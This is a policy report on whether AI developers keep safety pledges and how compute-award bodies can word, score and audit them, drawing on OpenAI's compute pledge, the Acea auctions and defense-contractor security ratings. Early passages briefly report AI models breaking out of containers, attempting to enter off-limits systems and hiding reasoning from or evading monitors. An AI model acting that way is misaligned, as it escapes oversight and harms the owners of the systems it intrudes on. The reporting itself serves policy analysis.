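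In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it when Astra reached that level. OpenAI had not promised to finish the update by then, but the update was meant to settle in advance how it would handle a model like Astra.

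The pauses were expensive, though OpenAI hasn't published a total. It says the stricter security rules brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." New systems that watch the models for dangerous behavior add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work they monitor. (This has nothing to do with OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20% of its compute to safety research.)

Outsiders can't confirm how much the pauses hurt OpenAI. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz called them more than empty talk, but thought a skeptic could reasonably expect them to amount to little, or to be mostly what OpenAI would have had to do anyway. The newsletter also quotes Joshua Saxe, who thought OpenAI was acting in its own interest, since nobody wants to train models that keep breaking out of their containers and exposing their owner to lawsuits. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026),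 Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the effort legitimate but said it also served OpenAI's interests, because more of its researchers would have quit without a pause.

These motives make the episode weaker evidence about whether companies keep their safety pledges. OpenAI had just suffered a public disaster and might have stopped the same work without any framework. A better test would be a pause that a company's rules require before anything has gone wrong. The Astra restrictions, which held back parts of the work for several weeks, come closest because OpenAI imposed them after internal tests of a model that hadn't attacked anyone.

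Astra's release is harder to assess. OpenAI had promised not to release a Critical model until safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and on September 1 it declared that Astra's safeguards did so. It had some good evidence for this. In tests modeled on the Hugging Face attack, an older model running without its usual safeguards tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time, while Astra never tried. But two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than the older model at hiding its reasoning from monitors, and could sometimes evade them when testers told it to. OpenAI weighed these findings itself. Under its framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject.

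Anthropic took the opposite position that August. Axios reported that the company saw no need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, although its models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic may have been right, but it had dropped its pause pledge six months earlier, so there is no way to know whether it would have kept the pledge.

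### Results by outcome

These cases are too few and too varied to produce a delivery rate, but they do suggest which pledges to trust. Most companies that promised to publish a document by a certain date did so, and it is easy to see which did not. Four leading developers made promises to stop, then loosened the terms before the public could see any of those promises tested. An awarding body that assumes a 50% chance of delivery for a compute pledge might therefore assume a higher chance for a promise to publish test results by March. It should assume a chance well below 50% for a promise to pause that the developer can rewrite on its own.

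| Outcome | Pledge | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | About ten of the sixteen Seoul signers did, although xAI's was a draft |
| Kept late | xAI: finish its draft framework within three months | Took about six months |
| Kept late, but disputed | Google: report publicly on significant new models | The Gemini 2.5 Pro report came about three weeks after release; no deadline existed |
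| Partly kept, on a strict reading | OpenAI: halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards | Paused some Astra work and continued the rest under new rules |
| Rewritten before it fell due | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: pause if a model becomes too dangerous | All four weakened the pledge, some by making it depend on competitors |
| Broken | Z.ai: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | None published by June 2026 |
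| Cannot be judged | Eleven White House signers: protect unreleased model weights | No public evidence either way |
| Cannot be judged | OpenAI: release a Critical model only with sufficient safeguards | OpenAI alone decided that Astra's were sufficient |

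## Wording a pledge so that it can be judged

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety on July 5, 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged 20% of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. No award depended on this promise, but a bidder for compute might well make a similar one. People still disagree about what OpenAI's promise meant.

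One disagreement is about who would get the compute. The announcement's opening lines seem to give it to the new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. But further down, the announcement calls the team OpenAI's main bet and adds that "we expect many teams to contribute."

OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to 20%. Executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. The six spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike had said publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute." The "1% or 2%" in the article is one person's example of how little OpenAI could give in each of the first three years if it left most of the compute for the fourth, not a measurement of what the team received.

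In July 2024, five U.S. senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the pledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was upholding it and had always meant it to cover safety work across the company. His reply included no figure for the compute used so far. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company," NDTV reported.

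OpenAI is right that it said in the announcement it expected several teams to take part. But "safety efforts" covers far more than superintelligence alignment. In the announcement, OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on problems such as misuse and bias.

### How much compute was 20%?

The other disagreement is about the total from which OpenAI would take the 20%. The senators asked about 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources," without mentioning what it had secured by July 2023. In 2023, The Decoder had reported the pledge as 20% of "today's secured computing power," while the South China Morning Post had reported it as 20% of the power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years."

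An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let one unit be the work a fixed number of chips can do in a year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units at the start, and its capacity over the next four years was 100, 200, 400 and 800 units.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the starting stock, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
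| One fifth of the starting capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| One fifth of each year's capacity | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

The largest total is fifteen times the smallest. The words "secured to date" fit the first two readings better than the third, but either of those two could be right. One of Kahn's sources said the team itself never learned whether it would get 5% a year or 20% a year.

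The assumption that capacity doubles every year is plausible. Elizabeth Warren, another senator, later listed deals in which OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle. Dollar totals don't convert directly into chips, but OpenAI clearly expected to have far more compute than in 2023.

Growth like this gives OpenAI a reason to delay. Under the first reading, it could provide all 20 units in the first year, when they would take up 20% of its capacity, or in the fourth, when they would take up 2.5%. It could therefore provide nothing for three years and still keep its pledge by using a small share of its capacity in the fourth.

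Whether OpenAI broke the pledge depends on how you read it. If OpenAI promised the compute to the Superalignment team, it broke the pledge, assuming Kahn's sources are right. If it promised the compute to alignment work anywhere in the company, outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping the pledge, and the four years don't end until July 2027.

### The parts of a checkable pledge

Most of these disputes come from gaps that OpenAI could have filled in a page.

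| Part | The 2023 announcement | What the wording has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "We" | Which companies the pledge binds, and whether a particular team must get the compute |
| Action | "Dedicating" compute | Whether setting a budget is enough, or the chips must actually run |
| Quantity | 20% | Whether this is a minimum or an average |
| Denominator | Compute "secured to date" | The total in a stated unit, and whether it includes idle chips and chips on order |
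| Dates | "The next four years" | How much is due in each year |
| What counts | "Superintelligence alignment" | Which work qualifies, and how to treat doubtful cases |
| Evidence | Not mentioned | Which records the developer supplies, when and to whom |
| Who decides | Not mentioned | A named judge other than the developer |
| Sale or new rules | Not mentioned | Whether a buyer inherits the pledge, and who may revise it |

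The denominator and the definition of safety work need the most care, because a developer can greatly change its result through either one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that companies publish how they use their compute, gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for research that makes its models more capable, 4% for other research, 4% for programs that watch for misuse, and 21% for serving customers, with 7% idle. If only the other research counts as safety work, the company's safety share is 4% of all its compute. If the misuse monitors count too, and the company leaves out customers and idle chips, the share is 8 out of 72, or 11%. Even the 4% may be too high, since some of that research may have nothing to do with safety.

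If a pledge counts monitoring toward its research quota, a developer could meet the quota without doing any research. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's monitors add about 20% to the compute used by the work they monitor. At that rate, a developer with 100 units of compute that used 50 on monitored work would need another 10 for the monitors, and those 10 would satisfy a 10% pledge. Monitoring is useful, and an awarding body may want to pay for it, but the body should ask for it separately from research.

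Research is harder to classify. Teaching a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government require developers to spend a minimum share of compute on safety. It expects most research to improve both safety and products, so it would also make developers publish the results and most of the code. A developer that used its safety compute to improve its products would then be using its own compute for work that also benefits its competitors.

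The AI Futures Project acknowledges that researchers may avoid testing the developer's best models, which most need testing, if publishing the code would reveal how those models work. The group would therefore let auditors approve exceptions to publication. It would also start with a minimum of around 5%, so that little harm would follow if developers misused all of it, and raise the minimum to perhaps 25% once the rules worked.

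A definition also has to hold up when companies relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work toward the limit than leave out work that speeds up AI. For a safety pledge, the same caution means that doubtful projects don't count toward the amount pledged.

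### The pledge as a clause

If OpenAI had made its pledge to win an award, the agreement could have included this clause. It uses the second reading and the numbers from the example.

1. In each of the four years from July 5, 2023, OpenAI and the companies it controls will use at least 20 units of compute on superintelligence alignment research. This is one fifth of the 100 units a year that OpenAI had secured on that date. An annex defines the unit and lists the chips.
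2. Any team may do the research. Budgets and reserved chips do not count until the chips run the work.
3. Work counts if its main purpose is to find out how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent, and if OpenAI publishes the results within six months. The assessor may allow exceptions to publication for security. Product development, routine monitoring and tests before a product's release do not count. Neither do doubtful cases.
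4. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, OpenAI will give the assessor its compute records and a list of projects, and will publish the total.
5. The awarding body appoints the assessor and OpenAI pays the fee. The assessor decides whether OpenAI has met the amount. Either side may appeal once to a named arbitrator.
6. OpenAI may change its research plans after giving 30 days' notice and publishing its reasons. Any change to the amount, the dates or the definition of qualifying work needs the awarding body's written consent.
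7. Anyone who buys OpenAI or takes over the compute also takes on this clause. If a new law forbids part of it, the rest remains in force and the assessor proposes the closest lawful replacement.

The clause still needs a penalty to make it a condition. An awarding body that wanted the third reading would change the first item to "20% of the compute available to OpenAI in that year." Under the example's numbers, this would require 300 units instead of 80, so bidders would probably offer a lower percentage. The awarding body should write the clause itself and leave only the percentage blank. Otherwise, a bidder offering 20% of its starting stock (20 units) could look more generous than one offering 10% of each year's capacity (150 units).

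The fourth item is not an unusual request in 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute.

### Who may revise a pledge

A developer can't know in 2023 what research will be useful in 2027, so a pledge that nobody can change may waste compute. Good wording, such as promising a percentage of the award instead of a fixed amount, removes some of the need for changes. If a chip shortage cuts an award from 100 units to 60, a 10% pledge falls from 10 units to 6 without anyone revising it, whereas a pledge of 10 units would take up 17% of the smaller award.

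A developer that can revise its pledge freely can respond fastest, and an honest one might use that freedom well. But the awarding body then gets only as much safety as the developer still wants to provide. Four leading companies used this freedom to loosen their promises to pause. A bidder that knows it can revise its pledge freely also has little reason not to promise 30%.

A requirement to give notice and reasons is a very small burden on an honest developer. It gives the awarding body time to object and keeps the original promise on record. But it probably won't deter a developer that expects nobody to react, since companies that dropped their climate targets got no press coverage for it. Notice is more useful when the awarding body still has something to withhold, such as the next batch of chips.

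Requiring consent protects the awarding body best, but officials may refuse a sensible change because they don't understand it or fear looking weak. They may also agree too easily, as Latin American governments often did when companies asked to invest less than they had promised. Publishing the assessor's advice before each decision would make both mistakes harder to hide.

The sixth item in the clause therefore requires consent for some changes and only notice for others. Fixing the amount early has some theoretical support. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. Among the rules Gan tested that hold the safety share constant, committing before anyone knows how well safety research will work sacrifices little, except when safety work also makes models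 more capable. That exception could be common if the AI Futures Project is right that most research does both. Still, the result is a reason to doubt a developer that says it can't name any percentage until it knows more.

### Compute spent, tests run or harm avoided

The 20% promise is an input pledge, because it concerns what the developer puts in. Input pledges suit compute because an assessor can count chip time. But a developer can use all the compute it promised and learn nothing. It might give the work to its least experienced researchers, or choose projects just because they use a lot of compute.

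A process pledge commits the developer to a procedure, such as running a test or admitting outside experts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes an arrangement in which four outside organizations, including METR, assess the company's models and safeguards under protocols that cover how to settle disputes and when to publish. An outsider can usually tell whether a procedure took place, but the developer can meet a loosely worded pledge with an easy test. The pledge should therefore name the test or let the assessor choose it, and state what the developer must do if the model fails. A precisely worded pledge can still ask for too little, like OpenAI's promise to California to appoint one more director.

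An outcome pledge, such as "our models will cause no serious harm," is closest to what the awarding body wants, and it leaves the developer free to find the cheapest way to be safe. But serious harm is rare enough that a careless developer can avoid it by luck. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. The chance of three years without a serious accident is 97% for the careful developer and 86% for the careless one. If an accident happens, the awarding body learns about the carelessness too late to prevent the harm.

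The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this delay by having outside assessors estimate the risk in advance. A government could then require each company to keep its estimated risk of an existential catastrophe below, for example, 1% a month. Such a rule would reward a developer for withdrawing a misbehaving model, which a compute quota would not. The group admits that the estimates would be subjective and that companies would press the assessors for low ones. A bidder could therefore meet the limit by persuading the assessors instead of reducing the risk.

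For a compute award lasting a few years, the most practical combination is an input pledge for research and a process pledge for testing. Outcomes can still trigger duties. For example, the agreement could require a developer whose model breaks into an outside system to report the break-in within 24 hours and stop the work involved until the assessor agrees it can resume. The assessor could check both duties without deciding whether the developer had been careless or unlucky.

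## Scoring pledges when compute is awarded

Even when pledges are well worded, the awarding body has to decide how much each one should count, usually against other criteria such as price. Suppose one developer bids $90 million for a block of chips and pledges 10% of the chip time to safety research, while another bids $105 million and pledges nothing. The scoring rule determines which of them wins, and developers will write their bids to suit it.

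### Four ways to count safety

The simplest rule is a minimum that every bidder must meet. Under American federal law, for example, an agency generally can't award a contract until it has found the bidder "responsible," which includes having a satisfactory record on earlier contracts (Congressional Research Service, *Evaluating the “Past Performance” of Federal Contractors*, 2015). A minimum suits safeguards that no bidder should be able to trade for money, such as protecting model weights. But it gives bidders no reason to exceed it, and they may lobby the awarding body to set it low. If a promise is enough to meet the minimum, every bidder will make one.

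The awarding body could instead give points for promises, in what economists call a scoring auction. In the standard version, described in *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (2024), the buyer announces a formula that combines price and quality into a single score, and the highest scorer must supply what it bid. If the buyer can't enforce the bid, a bidder can gain points just by promising higher quality.

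British government departments use points like these for "social value," meaning benefits beyond the contract itself, such as apprenticeships or lower emissions. Since 2021, central government has generally had to give social value at least 10% of the score in its larger contracts. Evaluators mark the bidder's plan, so the points reflect how convincing it was. Unless the department later counts the apprentices hired, it may reward a well-written plan that the winner doesn't carry out.

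A recent rewrite of American procurement rules comes close to allowing unlimited points for promises. *Decoding a Revolution* (Panichelli, 2026) describes a new method for agencies that decide in advance to pay any fair and reasonable price for the highest quality. Evaluators can still mark down a plan they don't believe, but a bidder whose price stays reasonable otherwise loses nothing by promising more. The new rules also let agencies evaluate bidders in phases, which could give a ministry time to test a plan before choosing a winner.

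Points for past performance depend on what a bidder has already done, so promising more doesn't raise them. Bidders can game these points by working hardest on whatever carries the most weight, disputing bad ratings, or bidding through a new company with no record.

The last method is a price credit, an amount that the awarding body adds to a bid only to compare it with other bids. If each percentage point of chip time pledged to safety earns a credit of $2 million, the $90 million bid with the 10% pledge counts as $110 million and beats the $105 million bid. The winner still pays $90 million, so the awarding body has given up $15 million for the pledge. That cost is usually harder to see when pledges earn points. But a credit is just as easy to game as points, because the developer gets its $20 million credit whether or not it later does the research.

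### How Acea scored its contractors

The best evidence on points for past performance comes from Acea, which supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers in and around Rome. In *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023) studied ten years of Acea's audits. They were not fully independent, because they had helped design parts of the points scheme.

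Acea hires contractors to maintain and upgrade its electricity grid. After several deadly accidents, its managers decided in 2007 to measure how well contractors worked and to use the results when awarding future contracts. The contracts already contained penalties, but Acea never enforced them because the Italian courts were too inefficient.

Acea's list had 136 checks, covering things like materials, machinery, site safety and whether the workers were legally employed. Inspectors marked each check as passed or failed and left out any they couldn't inspect. An average audit scored 34 checks. Each check had a weight from 2 to 10, and a contractor's "reputation index" was the weighted share it had passed over the previous 12 months:

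$$RI = \frac{\text{total weight of checks passed}}{\text{total weight of checks scored}}$$

A contractor that passed a check with a weight of 10 and failed one with a weight of 2 would have an index of 10/12, or 83%. Acea then planned to award each contract to the bidder with the highest score $S$:

$$S = 0.75\left(1-\frac{\text{price offered}}{\text{reserve price}}\right) + 0.25 \times RI$$

The reserve price is the most that Acea would pay. On a job with a reserve price of €500,000, a careful contractor with an index of 90% bids €400,000 and scores 0.150 + 0.225 = 0.375. A careless one with an index of 50% bids €350,000 and scores 0.225 + 0.125 = 0.350. The careful contractor wins, although it charges €50,000 more. Under this formula, three points on the index count as much as one percentage point of discount. A contractor that raised its index from 25% to 90% could therefore raise its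 bid by almost 22% of the reserve price and keep the same score.

Acea chose the sites at random each week. It also randomly grouped its 12 inspectors into teams of three and assigned the teams to sites, so a contractor couldn't count on getting inspectors who favored it. The inspectors' pay and promotion didn't depend on the marks they gave.

Contractors with fewer than seven audits in the past 12 months, including newcomers, received the average index of the bidders in that auction. If Acea had given newcomers zero, they would have had to offer a discount 30 percentage points larger to match a rival with an index of 90%. But giving newcomers the average gives a contractor with a poor index a reason to bid through a new company, unless the buyer links the two companies.

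### What changed when audits began to count

The new audits started in October 2007. At first Acea told contractors only that it was modernizing its paperwork. On December 20 it announced that the results would count in future awards. At four more meetings over the next 13 months, it told each contractor its own index and showed everyone the distribution of indexes.

Compliance rose from about 25% before the announcement to more than 80% before the first scoring auction in May 2010, and then settled near 90%. These are the averages for four of the twelve groups of checks:

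| Group of checks | Before the announcement | After it, before scoring | During scoring | After scoring ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site safety | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Orderly running of the site | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Carrying out the work | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Equipment and machinery | 70% | 93% | 96% | 95% |

No other utility ran the same audits, so Andreyanov and colleagues had no comparison group for these figures. Inspection alone seems unlikely to explain the improvement, though, because inspectors had already been watching contractors for two months when Acea made its announcement, and a statistical test found a sharp break in the trend at that point. Contractors also seem to have been responding to the points, since they improved most on the checks with the highest weights, which they had previously been the most likely to fail.

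Contractors were also more likely to pass checks on things they could fix quickly, like helmets and warning signs. Delays and cost overruns did not get worse, which suggests that contractors did not neglect work that wasn't on the list. Compared with other Italian utilities, the time Acea's customers spent in long blackouts fell by about 43 minutes a year, and the number of short blackouts fell by almost one a year. Acea had left its water network out of the scheme, and leaks there did not improve relative to other utilities, which makes it less likely that Acea had simply become better run.

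Acea paid little or nothing extra for this. Relative to those at other public buyers, winning discounts first grew by about 6% of the reserve price, as contractors competed for jobs on which they could earn a good index. They later shrank by about the same amount. Under the least favorable reading of the prices, Andreyanov and colleagues calculated an extra cost of €2.2 million a year and valued the reduction in blackouts at €6.6 million. They put the safety benefit at €3.5 million to €5.3 million, but that estimate relies on an engineers' rule of thumb about how many small violations lead to one death.

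Higher quality would normally cost more. Andreyanov and colleagues think the scoring auctions avoided this by making contractors compete more closely. A cheap but careless contractor could no longer count on beating an expensive but careful one, so both had to accept thinner margins. In their simulation, winners' profits were about 12% lower under scoring than in price-only auctions, and the discounts were almost identical. An earlier version of the study, *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016), put more emphasis on contractors no longer cutting corners after winning. Both explanations could be right, since one is mainly about price and the other about quality.

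### Why Acea stopped scoring

Acea held only about 35 scoring auctions before a new management team went back to awarding contracts on price alone in June 2011. Contractors had strongly opposed the scheme, perhaps because it was reducing their profits. It was also unclear whether the scheme was legal, because European rules encourage buyers to score bids but restrict them from scoring the bidders themselves, in case they favor firms they already know.

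The audits continued, and inspectors gained the power to stop a job after a major violation until the contractor showed it was fixing the problem. Compliance was still around 90% in 2017.

The timing makes it hard to say how much the scoring achieved. Most of the improvement came before the index affected any awards, and it lasted for years after the index stopped counting. The announcement clearly mattered, but the power to stop work may have kept standards high later. Acea's managers gave another explanation, that contractors had become better managed, and those changes could have outlasted the reward. The case still gives awarding bodies a reason to announce their scoring rules well before the first award, because bidders may start improving as soon as they believe the rules will count.

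### Would it work for compute?

Andreyanov and colleagues consider the system suitable only where a buyer holds many auctions for similar contracts. Acea awarded about 43 contracts a year, usually with about 11 bidders for each. A contractor needed at least seven audits to get its own index, and seven average audits contain almost 240 checks. An AI developer, by contrast, might have only five earlier pledges that anyone can judge. A developer that keeps only half its pledges has a 19% chance of keeping at least four out of five, so a good record of that length could easily be luck.

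Quarterly checks would help by producing 12 results over a three-year award. These would be less informative than results from 12 separate awards, because a developer that disbands its safety team in the spring will probably fail the summer and fall checks too. Awarding bodies could also share their records if they agreed on what counts as safety research.

Acea's engineers believed their list covered everything that matters in a grid job, but nobody has such a list for AI safety. A developer could keep perfect chip logs, publish every test report on time and still release a dangerous model. If developers respond to weights as Acea's contractors did, they will concentrate on whatever earns the most points. The awarding body should therefore give the most weight to checks that are hard to pass without doing the safety work, such as a test that an outside assessor picks at short notice.

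Acea was also the largest buyer in its market, whereas a developer may be able to rent chips from several companies. Such a developer may not care much about losing points with one ministry, and may decide not to bid. Of the 70 contractors that bid for Acea's work before the announcement, 36 never bid again, and only three new ones started bidding. The departures were gradual and may have had other causes, and each auction still drew about 11 bids because the remaining contractors bid more often. But a compute award with only five bidders would have much less competition if half of them left.

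### Missing and inflated ratings

American federal agencies score past performance on a far larger scale than Acea did. Officials rate contractors on factors such as quality, cost and timeliness, and agencies generally have to consider past performance when they negotiate later large contracts. These ratings depend mostly on an official's written judgment, and the federal system has no equivalent of Acea's simple checks by randomly chosen inspectors.

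For a long time, most required ratings did not exist. GAO's *Federal Contractors* (2009) estimated that, at the agencies it examined, only 31% of contracts that needed a rating in fiscal year 2007 had one. In one case, the Army gave a $280 million munitions contract to a company that had already defaulted on several others, and the company defaulted again. The contracting officer said that the earlier defaults would have affected the decision if information about them had been available.

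The agencies have improved since then. The government-wide completion rate rose from 32% in April 2013 to 49% a year later, according to GAO (2014) figures reported by Wasko (2014). But GAO's *Federal Contractors* (2024) found that agencies had failed to enter about one in seven contract terminations from fiscal years 2019 to 2023 in the database meant to warn buyers. They had entered roughly 2,150 and missed 335.

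Existing ratings are often hard to trust. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Audits on Assessing Contractor Performance* (2017) examined 238 Pentagon reports and found that in 174 of them the written account did not justify the rating. The auditors did not choose the reports at random. Some of the ratings may have been correct and only badly explained, but others were too high. POGO's *Watchdog Finds Uneven Assessment of Army Contractors* describes an audit that found officials had rated some contractors "exceptional" or "very good" when the written record supported only "satisfactory."

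*Exploring the Efficacy of the Government's Current Use of Past Performance Information* (Hawkins, 2013) found that officials said they would not hire the contractor again in only 1.5% of reports from fiscal year 2010. Nearly all the contractors may have been good, but a rating that almost everyone passes doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

Officials have reasons to rate contractors generously. Some told GAO that they might "water down" a rating if they expected the contractor to contest it, and that they worried about damaging relations where few companies could do the work. They also found it hard to separate a contractor's mistakes from the government's own changes of plan. The same could happen with compute, since there are few leading developers and they can afford good lawyers.

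More than 60% of the contracting officers GAO spoke to said that past performance rarely or never decides an award. But it can affect contractors when buyers do use it. One Air Force contractor lost a follow-on contract worth over $1 billion, mainly because of poor performance on the previous one, and then changed how it managed its work.

The House and Senate drafts of the 2026 defense act both proposed recording only contractors' serious failures (Edwards, 2025, *Congress Eyes ‘Negative-Only’ Evaluation System for DOD Contractor Performance*), but the final act left this out, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power has a similar system, in which a contractor that gets three points for breaches within 12 months can lose the right to bid for up to five years. Officials can't inflate praise in a system that records only failures. But an unrecorded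 failure looks the same as a success, and the missing terminations suggest that failures could often go unrecorded.

The final act does direct the Pentagon to issue guidance on judging bidders by methods other than past performance when a contract has few precedents, according to another law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Compute awards with safety terms also have few precedents, so an awarding body will need another way to estimate what a bidder will deliver.

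### Crediting a promise at what it will probably deliver

If a developer promises 10% of its chip time and the awarding body expects to receive 70% of whatever this developer promises, the body should expect 7% and give credit for 7%. The general rule is to multiply the size of the promise by the bidder's expected delivery rate, and to ignore any part of the promise above a cap:

$$\text{credit} = r \times \min(q,\ q_{\max})$$

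Here $q$ is the amount promised, $q_{\max}$ is the largest promise that earns credit, and $r$ is the expected delivery rate, meaning the average share of a promise that the body expects to receive.

This rate is usually higher than the chance of full delivery, because a developer that falls short may still deliver something. Suppose a compute pledge has the 50% chance of full delivery suggested by the concession data, a 20% chance of half delivery, and a 30% chance of none. The expected delivery rate is then 0.5 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 60%.

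A developer's own record can raise or lower this starting estimate. One simple method counts the estimate as a few earlier pledges. If the estimate is 0.6 and counts as four pledges, a developer that fully delivered four of its five real pledges and nothing on the fifth has a rate of (4 × 0.6 + 4) / (4 + 5), or 71%. The choice of four is a judgment, and a higher number would give the developer's record less weight.

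A newcomer would start at 60%. This seems safer than giving it the average of the other bidders, as Acea did, because the average depends too much on who takes part when there are only three or four bidders. A new subsidiary should inherit its parent company's record. The awarding body or an outside assessor should supply the records, since bidders have a reason to overstate their own performance.

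Multiplying by the delivery rate isn't enough on its own. If every bidder has a rate of 60%, the largest promise still earns the most credit. The rate also comes from promises of ordinary size and may not hold for a much larger one. Suppose a newcomer is willing to spend only 6% of its chip time on safety, whatever it promises:

| Promise | Credit without a cap | Credit with a 10% cap | Amount delivered |
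|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 30% | 18% | 6% | 6% |
| 60% | 36% | 6% | 6% |

Without a cap, the newcomer can earn six times the credit by raising its promise from 10% to 60%, while the awarding body gets no more research. A developer that expects to escape any penalty has the strongest reason to inflate its promise. The highest promise also tends to be too high even when every bidder is sincere, because of the winner's curse.

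Some scoring formulas make the problem worse by giving full marks to the largest promise and scaling the others against it. If the largest promise is 60%, a 10% promise gets only a sixth of the marks. A fixed scale prevents one bidder's exaggerated promise from lowering everyone else's score.

With the 10% cap, the newcomer gets 6 percentage points of credit for any promise of 10% or more. The established developer with a delivery rate of 71% gets 7.1 points for promising 10%. Most bidders will probably promise exactly 10%, because credit rises with the promise only up to that level. Their delivery rates and prices will then decide the award. At $2 million a point, the established developer's lead is worth $2.2 million, which is appropriately modest for a record of only five pledges.

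The cap's drawback is that a developer that really would spend 30% on safety gets no more credit for its promise than one that would spend 10%. The awarding body could reduce this problem by giving less credit for each additional percentage point instead of stopping at 10%. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* lists formulas with such diminishing returns among those that buyers use. The awarding body could also raise the cap for a bidder that hands control of the promised chips to an assessor before the award, since that pledge would no longer rest on the bidder's word alone.

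Nobody has enough data to calculate the right cap on credit for safety pledges when compute is awarded. A sensible starting point is the largest safety share that any developer has been shown to deliver, or a lower share if the awarding body would not pay for research beyond it. The agreement should still bind the winner to everything it promised, including anything above the cap, so that a developer can't pledge 30% in its bid and then sign an agreement for only 10%.

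The delivery rate should also depend on the type of pledge. A promise to publish test results by a fixed date would earn a higher rate than a promise to spend compute, and a promise to pause would earn little or no credit if the developer can rewrite it. Protection for model weights is better as a minimum requirement, so that no developer can make up for poor security by promising more research.

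## Checking whether a pledge is being kept

An awarding body can't estimate a bidder's delivery rate, or notice a breach, unless someone checks what the bidder has done. The cheapest method is a self-assessment, in which a firm reports whether it meets each requirement. For years, the US Defense Department has relied on self-assessments to learn whether contractors protect their computers, as they promise when they take a contract.

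### Defense contractors that scored themselves

Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information must meet 110 security requirements. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, so the lowest possible score is −203.

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021 while working for the Army and Air Force. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, meaning it had lost 252 points instead of 6. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company agreed to pay that amount to settle a whistleblower's lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which prohibits knowingly submitting false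 claims for government money. MORSECORP may have believed the 104 when it reported it, but it left the figure in place for eleven months after the consultant's warning.

Government inspectors have found weak security at other contractors too. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) covered nine contractors, according to PubKGroup's *Findings of DoD Audit and Recommendations for Cyber Enforcement*. Some hadn't scanned their networks for weaknesses, and some hadn't fixed serious ones. Government assessors later gave LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, a score of −170, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a news log kept by the compliance software vendor Secureframe. Nine audited contractors and two legal cases can't show how many contractors overstate their security, and the legal cases are probably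 worse than average because investigators had a reason to pursue them.

Larger samples come from surveys paid for by companies that sell security services or software to contractors. In a survey of 302 contractors commissioned by CyberSheath, a consulting firm, the average self-reported score rose from −12 in 2024 to +51 in 2026, but the share who were very or extremely confident in their score's accuracy fell from 94% to 65%, Cybersecurity Dive reported. *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*, from the vendor Kiteworks, found that 96% were confident their score would survive scrutiny, although only 29% had both a current score on file and a government-authorized data platform.

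Kiteworks sells a platform for this purpose, and a contractor that keeps its data on its own servers may not need one, so the 29% is weak evidence of how many scores are wrong. Contractors' reported confidence also differs widely between the two surveys. CyberSheath's most useful figure is that 63% of contractors that had gone through an outside review passed on the first try. The other 37% presumably thought they were ready, since a company has little reason to book a review it expects to fail.

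### Certification and its suspension

The Pentagon's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which it created in 2020 and simplified in 2024. Contractors with the least sensitive information would still assess themselves. Those with sensitive defense information would need a private assessment firm to confirm every three years that they met the 110 requirements. Government assessors would examine contractors on the most critical programs. A contractor would need the right certificate to win a contract.

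This moved the check to before the award, when the Pentagon could still choose someone else. It also meant that somebody had to check the assessors. The Pentagon gave that job to a private body called The Cyber AB, under a contract that paid it nothing.

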